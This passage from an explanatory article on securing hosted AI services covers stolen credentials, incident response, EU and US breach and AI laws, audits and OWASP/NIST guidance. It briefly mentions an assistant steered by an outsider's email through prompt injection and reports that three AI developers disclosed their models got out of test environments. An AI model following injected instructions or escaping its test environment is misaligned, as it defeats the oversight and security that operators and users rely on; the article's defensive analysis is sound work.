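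The same thief was at first blocked from the AI models, but got access by gaining higher permissions and changing settings in the administrator's console. A cap therefore has to be set so that the credentials it limits cannot be used to change it.

### Secrets in logs, and old data

Credentials need to be removed from stored conversations, as from the logs described in the first section. A program can recognize and delete many provider keys because they begin with a fixed series of characters, but a password in an ordinary sentence looks like any other word. At Cursor, credentials from fewer than one customer in 10,000 were enough for the intruder to continue.

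Attackers search such places for credentials. Lowenstein Sandler's *Security Orgs Now Publicizing Impact Beyond Salesloft-Salesforce Integrations* describes a 2025 attack through Salesloft's Drift, a marketing tool, in which the attackers exported companies' customer records and searched them for keys and passwords. The attackers who broke into Qubole tested the credentials they found with TruffleHog, an openly available scanner. An operator can run TruffleHog on its own logs and transcripts and revoke any credentials it finds.

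Deleting stored sessions removes even the credentials that every scanner misses. Most of the sessions in Cursor's bucket dated from 2025, so they were at least nine months old when the intruder copied them. If Cursor had deleted sessions after 90 days, the intruder would have found only a fraction of them. However, the vendor could no longer use older sessions to train or test a model, and engineers couldn't look back at them. The vendor can keep information derived from each session, such as a topic label and a date, and delete the text.

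### The order of response

Suppose a developer at the invented operator installed the tampered Claude Code extension, and his laptop held tokens for the gateway's source code. A sensible order is:

1. Disconnect the laptop from the network.
2. From another, trusted device, revoke the tokens it held and end any sessions opened with them.
3. Look for accounts and keys that the intruder has created.
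4. Clean or rebuild the laptop, and only then put new credentials on it.
5. Check what each stolen credential could open, and treat any further credentials found there in the same way.

Isolating the laptop comes before revoking its tokens because the intruder's code may still be running. If the developer logs in on the laptop to replace a token, that code can capture his password and the new token. Malware can also check whether a stolen token still works and, once the token stops working, delete files or use another key before anyone has examined the machine. Cursor's extension installed a separate program that tried to reconnect about once a minute, so uninstalling the extension was not enough. Mynavi News reports that Cursor advised users to isolate the computer, then repair or rebuild it, and to use a trusted device to replace every credential.

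Disconnecting the infected laptop takes seconds, but the keys should be revoked immediately afterwards because the thief still has copies. If the theft happened at a vendor, the customer has no infected machine to isolate and can start by revoking the keys. Northflank went public about two hours after the first alert, judging by the times KIberblick and Bot Mutiny give. By then, a thief as fast as those Wiz followed could already have tested the keys.

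A customer has to revoke a stolen key with the provider that issued it, as Northflank instructed, because deleting it from Northflank leaves the thief's copy working. Revoking the key before installing a replacement may cause a few minutes of downtime, but that usually does less harm than leaving a thief with a working key. Engineers often prefer to install the replacement first so that the service never stops, which is reasonable for a routine change.

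In the cases Google studied, some intruders also created their own access by setting up hidden accounts, one of them disguised as an internal tool for reducing bills. Revoking the original key does not close these accounts. According to Cybernews, Fireworks' repairs included tighter controls against creating unauthorized credentials.

The search through logs and bills should go back to the earliest date the theft could have happened, which may be weeks before the vendor's notice. The operator must also decide when to tell A and B, and contracts and laws may set the deadline (see the next section).

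After a breach, a single credential left unreplaced can let an intruder back in. Cloudflare failed to replace one token and the credentials for three service accounts after the login company Okta was breached in October 2023. An intruder used them the next month to enter Cloudflare's internal wiki, bug database and source-code system, according to its *Incydent bezpieczeństwa w Święto Dziękczynienia 2023*. Zeabur says that credentials stolen in August may have enabled its October breach. Some of the keys stolen in the March attack on LiteLLM still worked almost five months later, although the affected organizations had said they had replaced them all, according to the researcher Kevin Beaumont, quoted in 24 Канал's *Понад 2500 жертв і терабайти таємниць* (2026). An operator can check that its old keys no longer work by trying each one with the provider.

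## What contracts, standards and laws require, and of whom

Once the invented operator has revoked its stolen keys, it must decide whom to tell and how soon, and somebody will ask who pays. Contracts and laws settle this, but only if people keep apart four questions that they often merge after a breach:

- Who caused the failure?
- Who could have prevented it?
- Who had promised to prevent it?
- Who is liable, meaning whom can a court or regulator make pay?

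### One leak and four parties

Suppose the operator rents its machines from a cloud host. Tenant A has uploaded a staff list with the home addresses of 300 employees, including the warehouse clerk's. A programmer at the operator writes a new export function but leaves out the condition that limits it to the user's own tenant, and a user at tenant B downloads the list.

| Party | Caused it | Could have prevented it | Had promised to | Liable in Europe |
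|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | No | No, its machines ran the query as written | Only to protect its own buildings, machines and network | Not for this leak |
| Operator | Yes, with B's user | Yes, with a row rule in the database | Yes, in its contract with A | Yes, to A and to the clerk |
| Customer A | No | Partly, by leaving out the addresses | Perhaps, in its privacy notice to staff | To the clerk, unless it proves it was in no way responsible |
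| Clerk | No | No | No | No, but he bears the harm |

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), A is the controller because it decides why and how to use the addresses. The operator is a processor, which handles them on A's instructions, and the host is a further processor that the operator has engaged. The clerk can claim compensation from A or from the operator. If both are responsible, a court can make either one pay the whole sum, and that one can then recover the other's share. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that the controller must prove its security was appropriate, and that a person's fear that their data will be misused can count as damage.

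Contracts often cap what the operator owes. Suppose the cap is one year's fees, €12,000, and a court awards the 300 employees €200 each, €60,000 in total. The cap doesn't bind the employees, who never signed the contract, but it may bind A, depending on its wording and national law. If A pays the employees and can recover only €12,000 from the operator, it loses €48,000 over a mistake it could hardly have prevented.

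If an intruder had instead entered through the host, as one did at a cloud provider that Fireworks used, the host's poor security would be one of the causes. A has no contract with the host, but under the GDPR the operator remains fully liable to A for a processor it engaged, such as the host.

### What the cloud contract leaves out

Cloud companies divide security work with their customers under what they call the shared-responsibility model. Amazon's version makes the host responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer for security "in" it. The boundary depends on what the customer rents. An operator that rents a bare virtual machine has to update the operating system, while one that rents a managed database leaves that to the host. Microsoft's version for AI separates the platform that runs the model, the application built on it, and the way people use the application.

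This works well for a building's locks or an operating system's updates, which belong to one layer, but several of the failures in earlier sections occurred between layers. A hosted vector database may offer a tenant filter, but the operator has to include it in every search. When an outsider's email misleads an assistant, the model provider, the toolmaker and the company that granted the access may each have supplied what they promised. When a customer gives a vendor a key, the customer is responsible for restricting it and the vendor for guarding it, but both can easily fail to check what is in the files it gives access to.

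The model also describes two parties, and AI services tend to have more. Customer A may never learn which model host the operator uses in busy hours. A's contract can require the operator to name its vendors, report a suspected theft within a fixed number of hours, and delete transcripts after a fixed number of days. These terms give A time to revoke keys and leave less to steal, but they don't stop an intruder.

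### The European rules and their dates

Four EU laws bear on a service like this one. The last column applies them to the invented operator.

| Rule | Who must comply | Applies from | First report due | The invented operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 | None in this article | Only if the service does a listed task, such as ranking job applicants |
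| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | "Without undue delay" | No, it only uses such models |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Makers of software and devices sold in the EU | September 11, 2026 | 24 hours | Only if it supplies software, such as a phone app |
| NIS2 Directive | Medium-sized and larger cloud providers, among others | National laws, due by October 17, 2024 | 24 hours | Yes, if it is large enough |
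| GDPR | Controllers and processors of personal data | May 25, 2018 | 72 hours for A, no fixed number for the operator | Yes |

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change their use, output or performance. It lists poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, deceptive inputs and attacks on confidentiality. A hijacked model file would fall under this, but nobody has to comply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed the high-risk duties, citing late technical standards among its reasons. According to an independent guide to the amended act, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the delay is 16 months for uses such as recruitment and 12 months for AI in regulated products, and nothing already in force was rolled back.

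A system already on the market when its compliance date arrives is exempt from these duties until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A provider that launches a system in November 2027 could therefore avoid Article 15 for some time. Frequent updates would make that harder, but what counts as a "significant" change is open to argument.

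The amending law also added fines for breaking two duties about suppliers. If A turned the operator's document assistant into a tool for ranking applicants, A could become the provider of a high-risk system, and the operator might have to give A information and technical access. The provider also needs a written agreement with the companies that supply the system's components. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, so the maker of a free gateway package would not need an agreement with A.

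Article 55 covers models that the EU considers capable enough to pose a systemic risk, which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Their providers must protect the model and the physical infrastructure behind it, and must report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2, 2026, but no fine appears to have been made public so far. The security duty covers the model, so it would not have helped the companies whose keys passed through a hijacked gateway.

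### Software makers must report, but many hosted services need not

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that companies supply in the EU as part of a business. Most of it applies from December 11, 2027, but since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, describes both kinds of event. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of either, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report later.

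LiteLLM's hijacked October release came six weeks after this duty began. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* lists an attacker's takeover of a release channel for security updates as an example of a severe incident. The duty bound LiteLLM's developers only if they earned money from the software, because the act otherwise doesn't count free software as a product. Selling support at a profit or using the software as a platform for paid services would count, so a company that sells services around a free gateway probably qualifies.

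Manufacturers do not have to report a flaw that no one has exploited. HiddenLayer's account of the ChromaDB flaw described a laboratory attack, so even a manufacturer that ignored such warnings for months would have had nothing to report. From December 2027, manufacturers must also fix flaws without delay, supply products with secure settings by default and list at least their top-level dependencies. The requirement for secure defaults is relevant to the programs that shipped without a login, if their makers earn money from them.

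Hosted services mostly fall outside the act. Its preamble excludes cloud services not designed by the product's manufacturer and places software offered as a service under NIS2. The act does cover remote processing that a product needs to work, and gives the example of a phone app that depends on its maker's database. A break-in at the invented operator's database isn't reportable under the act if the operator offers only a website, but may be if it also sells an app that relies on that database.

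Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that companies have to type each notice into a web form, and that a notice sent to the wrong national response team may be invalid. Open-source stewards, such as foundations that sustain a project without selling it, must start reporting in December 2027. Under Article 17 of the act, which Springlex reproduces, notifying does not in itself increase a company's liability. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* reports that national market surveillance authorities will enforce the rules. The act's article on fines takes effect in December 2027 with the rest of the act, so a manufacturer that misses a report now breaks the law without risking those fines.

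### NIS2 and the notice chain under the GDPR

NIS2 requires cloud providers to manage security risks, including those from suppliers, and their directors to approve the measures. As a directive, it binds companies through national laws. In May 2025 the European Commission sent formal warnings to 19 of the countries that had missed the deadline for passing those laws. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) applies directly and defines which incidents are significant. For a cloud provider, any suspected malicious breach of customers' data counts. An accidental leak that meets no other criterion counts only if it affects more than 5 percent of the service's users in the EU, or more than a million.

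NIS2 normally covers only providers with at least 50 staff, or with more than €10 million in both turnover and assets. A company as small as Zeabur would normally fall outside it, however many accounts a breach exposes.

The GDPR has no such threshold. A processor must protect personal data, follow the controller's instructions and get permission before it engages another processor. After a breach, the controller has 72 hours from becoming aware to tell the data protection authority, unless a risk to people is unlikely, and must tell the people themselves if the risk is high. The processor must tell the controller "without undue delay". Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities treats the controller as aware once its processor has told it, so delays accumulate along the chain. If the host takes d₁ hours to tell the operator, and the operator takes d₂ hours to tell A, the authority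 may lawfully hear as late as

d₁ + d₂ + 72 hours

after the host found the breach, provided that neither delay is undue. With three days at the host and five at the operator, this comes to 11 days, during which the clerk knows nothing.

The rule may become looser. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that governments had agreed a negotiating position in the Council on October 21, 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), controllers would have to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so. Each country would run one entry point for reports under several EU laws. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* says talks with the European Parliament will start once it has its own position. The 72-hour deadline remains in force until the Council and Parliament agree.

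The GDPR has the longest record of enforcement of these four laws, and regulators have used it against vendors as well as their customers. In 2022 the French authority fined Dedalus Biologie, a processor that supplied software to medical laboratories, €1.5 million after the details of nearly 500,000 patients leaked. In 2025 the British authority fined the software company Advanced about £3.1 million under the United Kingdom's version of the law, after intruders entered through a customer account that had no second login step.

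### The American rules

The United States has no general federal law on breach notification, but all 50 states have their own laws. Most apply to a name combined with a listed item, such as a driver's license number or a bank account with its password. These laws clearly covered Uber's drivers. They often don't cover chat transcripts, however private, because conversation isn't a listed item. As in Europe, the company that owns the data usually notifies the public, and a vendor notifies the owner.

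Deadlines vary. New York allows 30 days. California has also allowed 30 days since January 2026, with extra time to determine the scope of a breach. David reports that Uber filed with state attorneys general on November 10, 32 days after Fireworks told the company. Uber was not necessarily late, since it may have needed some of that time to find out which drivers the theft affected.

States also act against vendors. In 2023 Blackbaud, which hosts donor records for charities and schools, agreed to pay $49.5 million to 49 states and the District of Columbia over a breach that affected about 13,000 of its customers. The states had accused it of poor security and of giving slow, incomplete notice of the breach. The settlement is a closer precedent for a company that hosts AI models than any of the new AI laws.

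California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the largest models. The richest of these developers must publish how they protect unreleased model weights and report certain critical incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. These laws address catastrophic risks from the models themselves, so they would normally not cover a stolen gateway key or a missing tenant check at an ordinary AI service.

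The federal government has preferred agreements. On September 29, 2026, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. The companies should also ensure that their models don't break into other systems. The accord creates no new legal requirement, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method. It also leaves out most of the companies in the earlier sections, such as Fireworks and the makers of LiteLLM.

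### What an auditor samples

Business customers often ask a vendor for a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on whether a company's controls meet criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The security criteria are compulsory, and the company can add others, such as confidentiality. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. An ISO 27001 certificate shows that a company has a system for identifying and managing its security risks. Auditors check the system every year, and the certificate requires a full renewal every three years.

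Both kinds of auditor work from samples. Suppose 400 people left a vendor's project teams last year, and the auditor checks whether staff revoked the keys of 25 of them. If staff forgot 20 of the 400, the sample has a 73 percent chance of including at least one of those 20. If they forgot only one, the chance is 25 in 400, or about 6 percent. An audit is therefore much more likely to find careless habits than rare lapses like those that let an intruder back into Cloudflare.

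The auditor also draws the sample from the company's own list, which omits any key that nobody recorded, such as one in a published file or a pasted conversation. The company chooses which systems the report covers and may leave out its suppliers or research machines, so a customer should read the description of those systems before the auditor's opinion. David similarly argues that a customer can't learn from a SOC 2 badge what an AI vendor holds or what else the vendor can reach.

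### OWASP's lists and NIST's practices

OWASP publishes ranked lists of common weaknesses to guide developers and testers. Broken access control is first on its 2025 list for web applications, and software supply-chain failures are third. Its list for language-model applications begins with prompt injection and includes supply-chain weaknesses, weaknesses in vector search, and excessive agency, which means giving a model more rights than its task needs. A separate list for AI agents, released in December 2025, adds the misuse of tools and of the identities agents act under. OWASP's longer verification standard for web applications sets requirements to test against, which these lists do not.

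In its Secure Software Development Framework, the US standards institute NIST recommends that developers separate build environments, protect code from tampering, choose secure default settings and respond to reported flaws. A 2024 supplement applies these recommendations to AI models, including their training data and weights. In August 2025, NIST also proposed which controls from its general security catalogue to apply to particular uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents.

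The table estimates which approaches would probably have caught each of seven failures from earlier sections. Nobody has tested these estimates, and the OWASP and NIST columns assume a team that follows the advice carefully.

| Failure | SOC 2 or ISO 27001 audit | Testing against OWASP's lists | Following NIST's documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| PraisonAI's login off by default | Unlikely at an operator that didn't know of the component | Yes | Yes, through secure defaults |
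| WeKnora's unfiltered tables | Unlikely, auditors rarely test queries | Yes, with two tenants and every table | Probably, if its code tests cover tenants |
| Assistant steered to another hotel | No | Probably, through prompt injection and excessive agency | Partly, through limits on rights |
| LiteLLM's token beside the scanner | Possibly, if the audit covered the pipeline | Probably | Yes, through separate environments |
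| TanStack's altered cache | Unlikely | Possibly, the risk is named only in general terms | Probably, if the team treated the cache as part of the build environment |
| Credentials in Cursor's sessions | Possibly, through rules on deleting data | Probably | Partly |
| Timing of a shared cache | No | Unlikely | Only with an optional control on hidden channels |

Audits are worst at finding errors in a program's logic, which matter most in a pooled service. They are better at checking routine practices such as removing old accounts, and many intrusions start with lapses in those practices. After the certificate, the most useful document for a customer to request is the results of a test in which one tenant tried to reach another's data.

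### The argument over compulsion

The case for legal duties begins with who bears the loss. Let L be the total harm from a breach, s the share that falls on the operator, and Δp the amount by which a control lowers the yearly chance of a breach. An operator that considers only its own money will buy the control if its yearly cost is below

s × Δp × L

Suppose a control costs €40,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a breach from 4 to 2 percent. A breach would do €5 million of harm, of which the operator bears a fifth. The control would prevent €100,000 of harm a year on average but save the operator only €20,000, so the operator doesn't buy it. Customers could change that by paying more for a safer service, but A can't see the operator's queries to tell whether the service is safer, and the clerk isn't a customer. Fines and compensation raise s, the operator's share of the harm, and a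 mandate requires the control even when it costs the operator more than it saves.

There is limited evidence that breach-notice laws work. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) compared American states as they adopted these laws and found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by about 6 percent on average. The laws impose only a modest duty, and the study predates hosted AI.

Those who prefer voluntary standards reply that legislation moves more slowly than technology. The EU's experience supports them. Its lawmakers postponed Article 15 before it had applied to anybody, and admitted in the amending law that compliance had proved more burdensome than expected. By contrast, GitHub made a three-day wait the default in Dependabot within months of the spring's hijackings, without any law requiring it. The fixed costs of compliance also weigh most on small firms, which might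 drop a product or leave the market.

But the Dependabot case is weaker support for voluntary choice than it seems. Few of the popular repositories in Tanaka's study had turned on the wait while it was optional. The change came when GitHub changed the default, which it could do alone because it controls the tool. No company has similar control over tenant checks across the world's AI services.

The largest developers had made voluntary promises before the new accord. In the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies promised to test their systems' security before release, partly through independent experts. Three years later, the accord again calls for outside evaluation, from a partly different group. By then, three of its signatories had disclosed that their models got out of test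 environments. Those disclosures count in favor of the voluntary approach, and outside testing may also have prevented other incidents, though nobody can count them.

Britain's Cyber Essentials certificate is voluntary, but the government requires it for some of its own contracts. The government says that organizations with the scheme's controls make 92 percent fewer insurance claims. Careful organizations are more likely to join, however, so the controls can't account for the whole difference.

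Who pays an auditor may matter as much as whether the law requires an audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories already had to undergo pollution audits. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid tended to report emissions just under the limit when the true figure was higher. For other factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. A vendor picks and pays the firm that writes its SOC 2 report, and the 2026 accord leaves each signatory to find its own evaluator. Security is harder to measure than pollution, so the effect may not fully apply, but a law that only made today's audits compulsory would leave auditors with the same incentive to report favorably.

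Legal requirements are most likely to work where an outsider can check compliance without judging the engineering. For example, anyone can see whether a newly installed program asks for a login, and two dated emails show how long a vendor took to warn its customer. The GDPR generally gives controllers 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the regulator, but it requires processors only to notify the controller "without undue delay". A fixed deadline for processors would need no technical standard, and it would shorten the part of the notification chain that customers control least.
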